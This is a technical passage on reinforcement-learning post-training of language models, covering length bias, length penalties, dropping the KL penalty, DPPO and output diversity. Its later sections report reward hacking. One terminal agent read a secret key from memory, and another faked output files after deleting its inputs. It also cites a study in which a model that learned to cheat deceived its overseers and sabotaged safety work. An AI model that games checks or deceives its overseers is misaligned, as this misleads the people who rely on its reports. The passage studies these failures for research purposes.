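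The gradient is also a sum over tokens. All pairs start with the same weight of 0.5, so a pair of 500-token responses can produce a gradient up to ten times as large as that of a pair of 50-token responses. The gap narrows during training because the policy soon ranks the long pair confidently, which reduces its weight. In the example, the long pair's weight falls to 0.12 and the short pair's only to 0.45. The long pair has ten times as many tokens, so its gradient can still be more than twice as large.

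A difference in length within a pair can also lower the loss. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-likelihood of every token in both by 0.02, then $\delta^+$ is 8 and $\delta^-$ is 2, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.437. It falls even though the policy's confidence per token rose equally for both responses. If chosen responses are usually longer, the policy can lower the loss in this way without learning what made them better.

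### Why dividing by length can favour long wrong answers

GRPO's standard loss averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. A response with advantage $A_i$ therefore gives each of its $|y_i|$ tokens a weight of $A_i/|y_i|$. Suppose two of four responses to a prompt are correct, so that subtracting the average reward gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5:

| Response | Weight per token, divided by length | Weight per token, undivided |
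|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.005 | +0.5 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.0005 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.005 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.0005 | −0.5 |

Each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer receives a tenth of the penalty on each token of a wrong 100-token answer, so training favours long answers among the wrong ones. It favours short answers among the correct ones because each of their tokens is reinforced more strongly.

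In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias as a possible cause of the steadily longer responses seen in models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning without SFT. Many researchers had read the growth in length as a sign of developing reasoning skills. The team found the same division in several open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where all sequences have the same length.

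Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes the division. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, writes the objective as

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

where $G$ is the number of responses to the prompt, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio that GRPO also uses, and $A_i$ is the reward minus the group's average. Dr. GRPO also drops the KL penalty and the division of advantages by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that almost every response gets right or wrong. Liu and colleagues report that their method stopped wrong answers from growing progressively longer while maintaining reasoning performance.

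Other experiments support the focus on wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a supervised method, one trained only on correct responses and the other on both correct and incorrect responses. The version trained on both produced longer outputs.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias shortens responses overall when most of them are correct and lengthens them when most are wrong. It predicts a modest effect in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that computes and clips a single probability ratio for each response and so discards many more tokens from the update.

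This dependence may explain why two recent recipes made opposite choices. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute divided the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token counts equally. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter reasoning model whose first stage of reinforcement learning also weighted tokens equally, and its responses grew longer. The second stage went back to averaging the loss within each response, which the developers credit with preventing uncontrolled growth in length. By then the model solved most competition problems, and if it did as well on its training questions, dividing by length would have favoured short correct answers. But the developers also removed the KL penalty and started the second stage from a newly distilled model, so their account does not isolate the effect of the loss.

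### Balancing, filtering and rewriting the data

The simplest correction to preference data is to discard pairs until longer and shorter responses win equally often. Singhal and colleagues did this separately for each size of length difference. On Stack Exchange data, balancing lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy's responses averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT data, balancing also removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD data, the correlation stayed at 0.62. Balancing therefore works only when a reward model can find other useful features in the data.

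For Olmo 3 Instruct, the Allen Institute instead filtered the chat and multi-turn parts of its preference data, keeping only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The chosen response may still be the longer one in most of these pairs, but the policy can no longer learn from larger differences. DPO on the filtered data produced much shorter answers and lower scores on mathematics benchmarks such as AIME and MATH. The institute's staff accepted the lower scores because they almost always preferred the model with shorter answers in informal tests.

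The loss was temporary. After reinforcement learning, the model that started from filtered data performed better than one that started from unfiltered data, and it trained more steadily. The team conjectures that the 7-billion-parameter model benefited because reinforcement learning limited responses to 8,000 tokens, and a model that reasons concisely can fit more useful work into that limit.

Kim and colleagues add new pairs instead of removing old ones. Suppose a long response A is preferred to a short response B, but the reward model prefers B to a rewrite of A at B's length. They add a training pair in which B is preferred to the shortened A. They also add pairs of equal length in which GPT-4o-mini has made one response worse, for example by removing details or substituting facts. From 50,000 original pairs, they produced about 412,000 training pairs.

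In PPO training of 3-billion-parameter policies, replacing the original reward model with the retrained one cut the average response length from 2,048 to 1,118 characters. The win rate against a Llama 2 chat model rose from 28% to 33%, and the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias towards longer responses, rose from 19% to 37%.

The reward model's own accuracy makes this improvement hard to explain. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter response, accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, so the model no longer favoured length but did no better than guessing. Its average on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, was also about 50%. Some of the new labels may also be wrong. When a shortened A loses to B, the method attributes A's original win to length alone, but the rewrite may have dropped the detail that made A better. The team reduced this risk by using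 a classifier to remove rewrites that changed the meaning.

### Removing length from the reward model

A developer can also correct the score instead of the labels. The simplest correction subtracts a constant amount per token, but this works badly when the bias is not proportional to length. Suppose a reward model gives 0.02 undeserved points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing for further tokens. If the developer subtracts 0.01 points per token, a 100-token response still scores 1 point too high, and a 300-token response scores 1 point too low.

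ODIN, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. Their sum has to predict the preference labels. Training also adds

$$\big|\rho(r_Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r_L, |y|)$$

to the loss, where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of responses. This pushes the length score to follow length and the quality score to be uncorrelated with it. After training, the developer discards the length score and optimises the policy on the quality score alone.

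A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line relationship. If the quality score rose up to 150 tokens and fell symmetrically after that, its correlation with length could be zero even though length still strongly affected it. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a small network $f$ that sees only the length of a response and tries to predict the reward model's score. The network maximises $|\rho(r, f(|y|))|$, while the reward model minimises

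$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}} + \big|\rho(r, f(|y|))\big|$$

Training alternates between the two, with eight steps each. The second term penalises any way the reward model still depends on length that $f$ can learn, whether linear or nonlinear.

The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs, trained a policy on them with DPO, and had GPT-4 compare the policy with the SFT model:

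| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer response was chosen (%) | Accuracy when the shorter was chosen (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 58.6 | 254 |
| Constant deduction per token | 79.8 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 244 |
| Bias fitting | 73.6 | 65.7 | 62.2 | 174 |

Bias fitting made accuracy far more even but lowered overall accuracy by 0.4 points. Its policy wrote the shortest answers and had the highest win rate. On Gemma2-9B, its lead over ODIN shrank from 3.3 points to 1.5. When the reward models instead selected the best of eight responses, bias fitting again had the highest length-controlled win rate on both base models, although ODIN selected slightly shorter responses on Qwen.

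ODIN did much worse when Kim and colleagues rebuilt it on a 3-billion-parameter model. PPO with this reward model halved response length, but the win rate fell to 11%, from 26% for the SFT model. ODIN's value seems to depend heavily on the base model and the implementation.

All these corrections remove justified rewards for length along with unjustified ones. If longer answers are better on average, a reward model that gives every length the same average score underrates them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed explanations, and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between reward and length may not be zero.

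### Length corrections in the preference loss

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but a developer can build a length penalty into its derivation. If the KL-penalised objective subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward of every response, solving for the reward as before gives an extra $\alpha|y|$, and the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta(\delta^+-\delta^-) + \alpha\big(|y^+|-|y^-|\big)\Big)$$

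Park and colleagues proposed this kind of length term in 2024. With α = 0.005, a chosen response that is 300 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 1.5. The pair's weight in the first update is then 0.18 instead of 0.5, because the length difference already accounts for much of the preference. If the chosen response is 300 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.82. Pairs in which the better response was chosen despite being shorter therefore influence training most.

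Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\delta^+}{|y^+|}-\frac{\delta^-}{|y^-|}\right]\right)$$

In the earlier example with 400 and 100 tokens, both averages are 0.02, so uniformly greater confidence leaves the loss at 0.693. Per-token averages are much smaller than sums, so this version needs a much larger β to have a comparable effect.

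SimPO, from Meng and colleagues (2024), also removes the reference model. It scores a response by its average log-likelihood per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin $m$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{c}{|y^+|}\log\pi(y^+\mid x) - \frac{c}{|y^-|}\log\pi(y^-\mid x) - m\right)$$

The constant $c$ sets the scale. A 400-token response with a log-likelihood of −400 averages −1 per token, so it scores higher than a 100-token response with a log-likelihood of −150, which averages −1.5, despite having a much lower total. Length can still affect the average, since adding a predictable closing paragraph raises the average of an otherwise surprising answer. Dropping the reference model saves memory, but the loss then has no term that measures drift.

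### Length penalties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a developer can simply deduct reward for length. Singhal and colleagues tried

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + \left(1-\frac{|y|}{N}\right)s$$

where $N$ is the longest desirable response and $s$ is a running estimate of the rewards' standard deviation. With $N$ = 200 and $s$ = 1, a 100-token response gains 0.5 points and a 300-token response loses 0.5.

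On RLCD, this reduced the average length from 94 to 72 tokens, but judges preferred the resulting policy to the one from ordinary PPO only 44% of the time. On the other two datasets, the reward never rose during training. When a reward model has learned little except length, a policy that cannot gain reward through length has little to learn from it. Strengthening the KL penalty and removing overlong responses also shortened the answers in some settings, though they remained longer than the SFT model's.

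A length penalty can be more useful when only part of the response is growing for the wrong reason. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) tracked the written reasoning separately from the final answer and found that, without a penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The penalty removed an easier way to earn reward than reasoning, so the answers were shorter and grew together with the reasoning.

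DAPO, a variant of GRPO from ByteDance, penalises only responses that come close to the length limit $L$. Over a final stretch of $B$ tokens, the penalty grows in a straight line:

$$r_{\mathrm{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L-B \\[2pt] -\dfrac{|y|-(L-B)}{B} & L-B < |y| \le L \\[2pt] -1 & |y| > L \end{cases}$$

If the limit is 20,000 tokens and the penalty rises over the last 4,000, a response of 16,000 tokens loses nothing, one of 17,000 loses 0.25 points and one of 19,000 loses 0.75.

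The DAPO paper also describes masking, which leaves overlong responses out of the loss. The argument for masking is that a response cut off at the length limit may have been on course for the right answer, so scoring it zero would punish sound reasoning. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the AI practitioner kalomaze objects that masking gives the policy no reason to avoid overlong responses, whereas a penalty does. This matters because long answers are not filtered out once people use the model.

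Masking also distorts the advantages of the responses that remain. Suppose two of four responses are overlong and score 0, while the other two score 1 and 0. DAPO computes the average, 0.25, before it masks the overlong responses. The correct response then has an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong one −0.25, whereas averaging over only these two would give +0.5 and −0.5. Masking also removes more of the training signal on hard problems, because they need longer reasoning.

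As evidence that masking does harm, kalomaze cites Open-R1, a project that used it. Open-R1's benchmark scores fell as rewards rose, but kalomaze concedes that too many other factors differed to prove the cause. The Allen Institute tried the same kind of filtering for Olmo 3 and found no consistent improvement. The best run in the DAPO paper used the penalty without masking, according to documentation that kalomaze quotes.

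Meta trained Muse Glimmer to respond at several lengths. For each prompt, Meta divided the sampled responses into subgroups, one for each level of reasoning strength, and gave each subgroup its own length penalty. Users choose a level from low to xhigh in the system prompt. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, training on all levels did not harm performance at the higher levels and helped keep chains of reasoning at those levels from growing unnecessarily.

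The arrangement slows training. The model acquires new abilities mainly from its long responses, and those abilities then spread to the lower levels. If every prompt is split among all levels, each training step contains fewer long responses, so Meta sent some prompts only to the higher levels and split the rest among all levels.

### What brevity costs on hard problems

Longer reasoning can be a legitimate way to solve a hard problem because it leaves room to check a result or try another approach, though it does not always help. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than its base model did, but that responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

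*Ring-Zero* provides figures for what a length limit costs. In the last stage of training, its developers divided the questions into three tiers of difficulty, with limits of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, and gave each tier its own system prompt. Any of the three prompts can then be used with any question. The scores are percentages of problems solved in two mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-style questions:

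| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8 | 52.5 | 54.1 |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8 | 74.1 | 70.8 |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4 | 78.4 | 72.7 |

Moving from low to medium adds about 5,700 tokens and raises AIME accuracy by 22 percentage points. Moving from medium to high adds another 12,700 tokens but raises AIME accuracy by only 0.6 points, though it still gains 4.3 points on the harder HMMT problems.

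These figures show why one penalty cannot suit every problem. If a correct answer earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens cost 0.002, the step from medium to high costs about 0.025 points. It gains 0.006 on AIME and 0.043 on HMMT, so a policy maximising this reward would stop at medium on AIME and continue to high on HMMT. A penalty of 0.005 per 1,000 tokens would stop it at medium on both and give up the 4.3 points. (The calculation applies the same average token counts to both competitions, although the harder one probably needs more.)

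Training one model for several lengths also lowered its scores here. Before the tiers were introduced, the model scored 93.2, 81.0 and 75.5 on the three benchmarks, 1.8 to 2.8 points higher than the high mode with the same extended context. The developers attribute the drop to a shortage of very long training examples and interference from the two shorter modes. Meta reported no such loss for Muse Glimmer, possibly because it reserves some prompts for the higher levels.

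## Training on verifiable rewards without a reference penalty

Many developers now train reasoning models and agents by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Most of the reward comes from checks, such as whether the final answer is correct or the tests pass, and developers expect these checks to have fewer exploitable errors than a learned score. Most of these recipes still limit how far the policy moves, but they measure from the policy that produced the latest samples rather than from the initial model.

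### Why developers dropped the penalty

A reward model can give a bad response an enormous score, and a policy can exploit that error with almost no increase in KL divergence. A check that awards only 0 or 1 rules out errors this large because it cannot score any response above a correct one. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models.

The penalty also slows learning. A policy that learns to reason at length writes text the reference model would almost never produce, so a penalty on drift discourages some of the change that developers want. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives this reason for omitting the penalty and relies on clipping for stability. *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a reasoning model, states that removing the penalty improved the policy without making training less stable.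 *SPELL* (2025), a method for training models on long documents, also sets β to zero to speed up convergence. It takes only one gradient step per batch, so clipping never takes effect either.

Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 without the reference penalty to allow less restricted updates, and they report that this led to neither overoptimisation nor instability. The claim about overoptimisation is doubtful, because the 32-billion-parameter model's chat score fell back to its level before DPO even though the training included chat. Interference from the other tasks could also explain the fall, and only a matched run with a penalty could show whether the penalty would have prevented it.

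Larger open-weight models are also trained without a reference penalty. According to Lambert, *GLM-5* (2026) states that Z.ai, the Chinese company that developed the model, removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert also reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. The model in *Kimi K3* (2026) has 2.8 trillion parameters, so not running a frozen second copy saves considerable computing resources.

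The most direct evidence on the trade-off comes from *Tmax*, in which Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete tasks in a command-line terminal. Their recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model from 21% to 33% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, but training runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but gave lower reward overall, so the final recipe sets β to zero and stabilises training in other ways. The comparison is of training reward, so it shows that the penalty slowed optimisation of the check, but not whether the penalised policy did the tasks more honestly.

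Some recipes still use the penalty. The GRPO recipe in *Mind the Domain Gap* (November 2026) sets β = 0.01, and DeepSeek-V3.2 varied the penalty's strength by domain.

### Why the sampling engine and the trained model disagree

The inference engine generates the responses, and a separate program, the trainer, computes the gradients. The two can give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights.

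Attempts to speed up training widen the gap. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used 20 machines to generate responses and only 8 to train on them, and the trainer still spent 75% of its time waiting for data. The institute therefore let the engine load new weights partway through a response and continue generating, which made generation up to four times as fast. The beginning and end of a long response may come from different versions of the policy.

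The problem seems to be worse for agents. Ivison and colleagues found that instability increased after about 10 turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5. Their terminal tasks often required more than 20, possibly making them more vulnerable because a small discrepancy can change a command, which changes the terminal's output and therefore everything the agent writes afterwards. Lambert, who worked on both Olmo 3 and TMax, concludes that drift from the sampling policy has become the main problem in such training, ahead of drift from the initial model.

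As a partial remedy, Ivison and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher precision, which greatly reduced the largest differences between the two programs for Qwen 3.5. They also sampled 32 responses per prompt instead of 8, which made training more stable.

### From clipping to a limit on divergence

Let $\pi_{\mathrm{samp}}$ be the policy as the engine ran it, and let $\rho_t$ be the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{samp}}$. With ε = 0.2, clipping stops the objective from pushing $\rho_t$ further from 1 once it leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

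Clipping does not limit a large ratio on a token with a negative advantage. Suppose the engine gave a token a probability of 0.001, the trainer gives it 0.05, and the response failed, with an advantage of −0.5. The ratio of 50 multiplies the gradient, so the token has a weight of 25 instead of 0.5. *Mind the Domain Gap* adds a second clip that removes the gradient for tokens with a negative advantage once the ratio exceeds 3.

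Masking drops a token from the update when its ratio leaves a permitted interval, whichever way the update would push it. Lambert classes GLM-5's method, IcePop, and the log-ratio interval used for Kimi as masking. A log-ratio interval from −0.69 to 0.69, for example, would drop any token whose probability had more than doubled or fallen by more than half. Olmo 3 instead keeps the token and corrects its weight through truncated importance sampling. The trainer multiplies the loss by the ratio of its own probability to the engine's for the same model weights, up to a fixed cap.

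All these methods measure a change by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a model with a large vocabulary. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, though the increase is less than one percentage point. Lowering a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which clipping allows, though the decrease is 19 percentage points. Clipping therefore blocks many harmless updates to rare tokens and allows some drastic ones to common tokens.

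Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), limits the total variation between the two policies at each position. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. An exact calculation would need too much memory, so the simplest version of DPPO divides the vocabulary into the sampled token and everything else. The total variation is then

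$$D_t = \big|\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \pi_{\mathrm{samp}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big|$$

For each token, the trainer first looks up the probability that the engine recorded and computes $D_t$. It then checks whether the update would push the token's probability further from the engine's value. If it would, and $D_t$ already exceeds a threshold δ, the trainer drops the token's gradient. Otherwise it keeps the gradient, weighted by $\rho_t A_t$ as usual. In the compact form given by *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), the mask is

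$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_t(\rho_t - 1) > 0 \text{ and } D_t > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table compares clipping at ε = 0.2 with DPPO at δ = 0.1, the threshold used for TMax:

| Probability when sampled → now | Advantage | Ratio | Absolute change | Clipping | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 → 0.01 | Positive | 100 | 0.0099 | Blocks | Allows |
| 0.99 → 0.80 | Negative | 0.81 | 0.19 | Allows | Blocks |
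| 0.50 → 0.65 | Positive | 1.3 | 0.15 | Blocks | Blocks |
| 0.50 → 0.65 | Negative | 1.3 | 0.15 | Allows | Allows |

Both methods allow the last update because it would bring the token back towards its sampled probability.

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should eventually train it to solve all of them. With no limit on drift, the gap between the engine's and the trainer's probabilities grew until performance collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. DPPO kept the gap small and reached almost perfect accuracy. DPPO also collapsed, however, when the team measured drift from the trainer's recomputed probabilities instead of those the engine had recorded.

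Qi and colleagues traced the collapse to a small group of updates. They prevented it by blocking only updates on tokens that had negative advantages and whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to prevent the collapse. They suggest that heavily penalising high-probability tokens damages what the model has already learned.

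Truncated importance sampling made training less stable in these experiments. But Olmo 3 uses it while also clipping relative to recomputed probabilities, and the model's scores were still improving when its longest run ended. The best choice may depend on the model, the data and the rest of the system. The evidence for DPPO is broader, since it also trained faster and more stably than GRPO in five larger setups with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. Ivison and colleagues found that it also reduced collapse in their terminal training.

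The theory behind DPPO provides less assurance than these experiments. Qi and colleagues prove that the true gain in average reward is at least the estimated gain minus

$$2\,\xi\, T(T-1)\, D_{\max}^2$$

where $T$ is the maximum length in tokens, $\xi$ the largest possible absolute reward and $D_{\max}$ the largest total variation at any position. For 1,000 tokens, a reward of at most 1 and a total variation of 0.1, this correction is about 20,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. A second bound uses the sum of the total variations over a response, but its correction also exceeds 1 once that sum passes 0.25.

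These bounds apply to whatever reward is used in training, so limiting drift from the sampler helps the optimiser raise the proxy reliably even if the proxy is poor. Qi and colleagues also trained two models with a learned reward model, and DPPO reached higher scores than GRPO, and sooner. That is an advantage unless the scores are wrong, in which case the policy reaches the overoptimised region sooner. Like clipping, DPPO measures drift afresh for each new batch, so it does not limit the total distance from the initial model.

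### What still keeps the policy near its start

Reinforcement learning without a reference penalty often changes a model less than one might expect. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) attributes this to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own samples. Many policies can solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to find one with a low KL divergence from the original model.

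Suppose a model answers a question correctly in format A 30% of the time and in format B 1% of the time, and is wrong the other 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples correct answers in format A thirty times as often as in format B, so it mostly reinforces format A. The resulting model might answer correctly in A 90% of the time and in B 3%, and be wrong 7% of the time. SFT on demonstrations written in format B might instead produce a model that answers correctly in A 3% of the time and in B 90%, and is wrong 7% of the time. Both models are right 93% of the time, but the KL divergence from the original model to the new one is 1.2 nats after reinforcement learning and 2.2 nats after SFT.

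Drift of this kind seems to predict forgetting. Lambert reports from *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted the loss of earlier abilities with an $R^2$ of 0.96. A developer could therefore estimate forgetting without testing every old ability. The reduction in forgetting came entirely from training on the model's own samples. Also lowering the probability of bad responses made no discernible difference.

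SFT minimises a forward KL divergence, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to any of the target's responses. The target in SFT is the set of demonstrations, so the loss does not penalise the model for losing abilities that the demonstrations don't cover.

Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, found that drift does not always predict forgetting well. After aggressive SFT on school mathematics, a 0.6-billion-parameter model kept 83% of its original scores on two unrelated benchmarks. A fresh copy kept 95% after on-policy distillation from that damaged model, and another kept 99% after reinforcement learning. All three had drifted almost equally far by Nie's measure, which compared the words in the models' texts. Because this measure was not a KL divergence, the result does not contradict *RL's Razor*, but it is a reason for caution about drift statistics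 other than KL divergence.

Nie's results also show that SFT need not cause forgetting. A gentler SFT run raised mathematics accuracy from 44.8% to 51.2% with almost no loss elsewhere, while reinforcement learning reached only 47.2%. A fair test of forgetting has to compare models that have learned equal amounts.

In a 2025 paper that Lambert summarises, Chu and co-authors compared how well reinforcement learning and SFT generalise. They trained models on one version of a task and tested them on another with slightly different rules. In a card game, for instance, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the models learned to give directions by compass point and then had to use left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed navigation task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT reduced it to 1.3%.

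Lambert interprets the collapse as the destruction of spatial reasoning that the model already had. Part of the collapse may have a simpler cause, since a model that kept giving compass directions would fail almost every test regardless of its spatial reasoning. In either case, imitation had made the model follow the form of its training examples closely.

The policy tends to drift little from the original model on the training task, but this tendency does not limit how far it can drift. If the original model seldom solves a problem but often finds a way to cheat on it, the closest high-reward policy is one that cheats.

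### Where output diversity is lost

The KL penalty was originally used partly to keep a model's responses varied, so one might expect removing it to reduce that variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

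| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss in the variety of the models' answers occurred before reinforcement learning. The Think models' variety dropped sharply at SFT, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this was because their reasoning examples came from only two models. The Instruct models learned from a wider range of sources and lost more variety at DPO. Preventing the Think models from writing out their reasoning did not restore it.

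Reinforcement learning can still narrow a model considerably on particular tasks. On GSM8K, it lowered the Instruct model's diversity by 37% of the base model's level, probably by making the model favour the most common correct method. *RAGEN*, a project on training agents over many turns, describes a more severe form, in which varied reasoning collapses into repetitive templates.

Some of the diversity that RL-Zero models kept has little value. On GSM8K they answered 49–61% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the Think model, so many of their varied answers were wrong. In story writing they kept almost all of the base model's diversity, but a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for the Think and Instruct models. Training also reduces diversity by removing wrong answers, which is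 a benefit. When only correct answers were counted, the loss of diversity was 83% as large as the total loss on an instruction-following benchmark and 38% as large on a programming one.

None of these models were trained with a KL penalty during reinforcement learning, so the study cannot show how much diversity a penalty would have preserved. For the Think models, it could have preserved little, because SFT had already removed most of the diversity.

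### Passing a check without doing the task

The argument for dropping the penalty depends on the quality of the checks. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the 14,601 tasks they had first generated for TMax. It flagged 76% for having a check too weak to establish that the agent had completed the task, and another 11% for exposing the answer or the tests to the agent. It found no problem in 8%. These are a model's judgements, and some of the reported weaknesses may be hard to exploit. The team had the same model repair most of the faulty tasks and discarded the rest.

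In a light review of the trained 9-billion-parameter model's benchmark runs, the team found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the task was to break a cipher, but the model read the secret key from the program's memory. In its written reasoning, it called this cheating and planned a correction, but it submitted the solution anyway. In the other, the model accidentally deleted the documents it had to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero because the benchmark's checks were strong enough. A weaker check during training could have rewarded the same behaviour. The team did not establish whether training had caused the cheating.

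An accurate check can still reward the wrong behaviour when it is only part of the score. In the gradient-regularisation experiments, for example, policies learned to earn easy formatting points.

Limits on drift from the sampler do nothing to prevent such cheating, and may even speed it up. If a cheat begins with a token that has a probability of 0.001, clipping stops pushing that probability up at 0.0012 in any one batch, while DPPO with δ = 0.1 lets it rise to about 0.101. The same freedom helps a policy develop a rare but valid solution, and the limit applies equally to both because the check gives them the same reward.

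A reference penalty can limit the effects of a wrong objective only if it is strong. Suppose the reference model never solves a hard problem honestly but passes the test by cheating once in 1,000 attempts. With a reward of 1 for passing and β = 0.05, the optimal policy cheats almost every time. Limiting cheating to 1% of attempts would require a β of about 0.43. On a problem that the reference model solves honestly once in 1,000 attempts, the same β would also limit the success rate to 1%. Restoring the small penalties of earlier recipes would therefore give little protection, and a strong penalty would prevent much of the learning that developers want.

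In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on exploitable coding tasks from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave worse on tests unrelated to cheating at code. It deceived its overseers about its goals, cooperated with malicious requests and sabotaged work on AI safety. Because the researchers had chosen vulnerable tasks and supplied the information, the study shows what learning to cheat can lead to, but not how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training.

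After ordinary safety training on chat prompts, the model behaved well in conversations that resembled those prompts but still misbehaved in some agent tasks. Preventing the cheating avoided this wider misbehaviour, and more varied safety training reduced it.

Another remedy was to explicitly permit the cheating in the training instructions. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The researchers think this is because a model that cheats with permission does not learn to associate cheating with acting against people's wishes. This method limits what else the model learns from a faulty reward, but developers still have to find and fix the fault if they want the model to do the task.

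## How evaluation detects, or misses, an over-optimised proxy

During training, a developer can measure the proxy reward after every update but can only estimate the quality it stands for. Detecting overoptimisation therefore requires a second measure that training does not optimise, and the choice of measure determines which failures the developer will notice.

### What developers watch during training

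Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting. Held-out examples reveal overfitting because the model does worse on them as it improves on its training examples. But Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* that an over-optimised policy gets better at the proxy even on new prompts. Scoring held-out prompts with the same reward model will therefore show steady improvement. The usual sign of over-optimisation is that the training reward keeps climbing while scores on other evaluations peak and then decline.

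Developers also log several other quantities, including entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. With only two possible tokens, entropy is 0.69 nats if they are equally likely and 0.06 nats if one has a probability of 0.99.

| Quantity | Pattern worth checking | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward and an independent judge's score | The reward rises while the judge's score falls | Overoptimisation |
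| KL divergence from the reference model | A sudden jump, or growth with no gain in quality | A bug, or drift that only the proxy rewards |
| Response length | Steady growth, or many responses reaching the limit | Length bias in the reward or the loss |
| Entropy | A fall towards zero, sometimes followed by a sharp rise | The policy has stopped trying alternatives, or training has become unstable |
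| Spread of rewards within a group | No spread | GRPO has nothing to learn from, because every advantage is zero |

Only the first row compares the proxy with something else. The other patterns are ambiguous, since entropy also falls when a model learns the right answer, and reasoning may grow longer because the problem needs it. The judge's criteria must also differ from the reward's. In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the same judges preferred the trained model when they had the training rubric and the original model when they did not.

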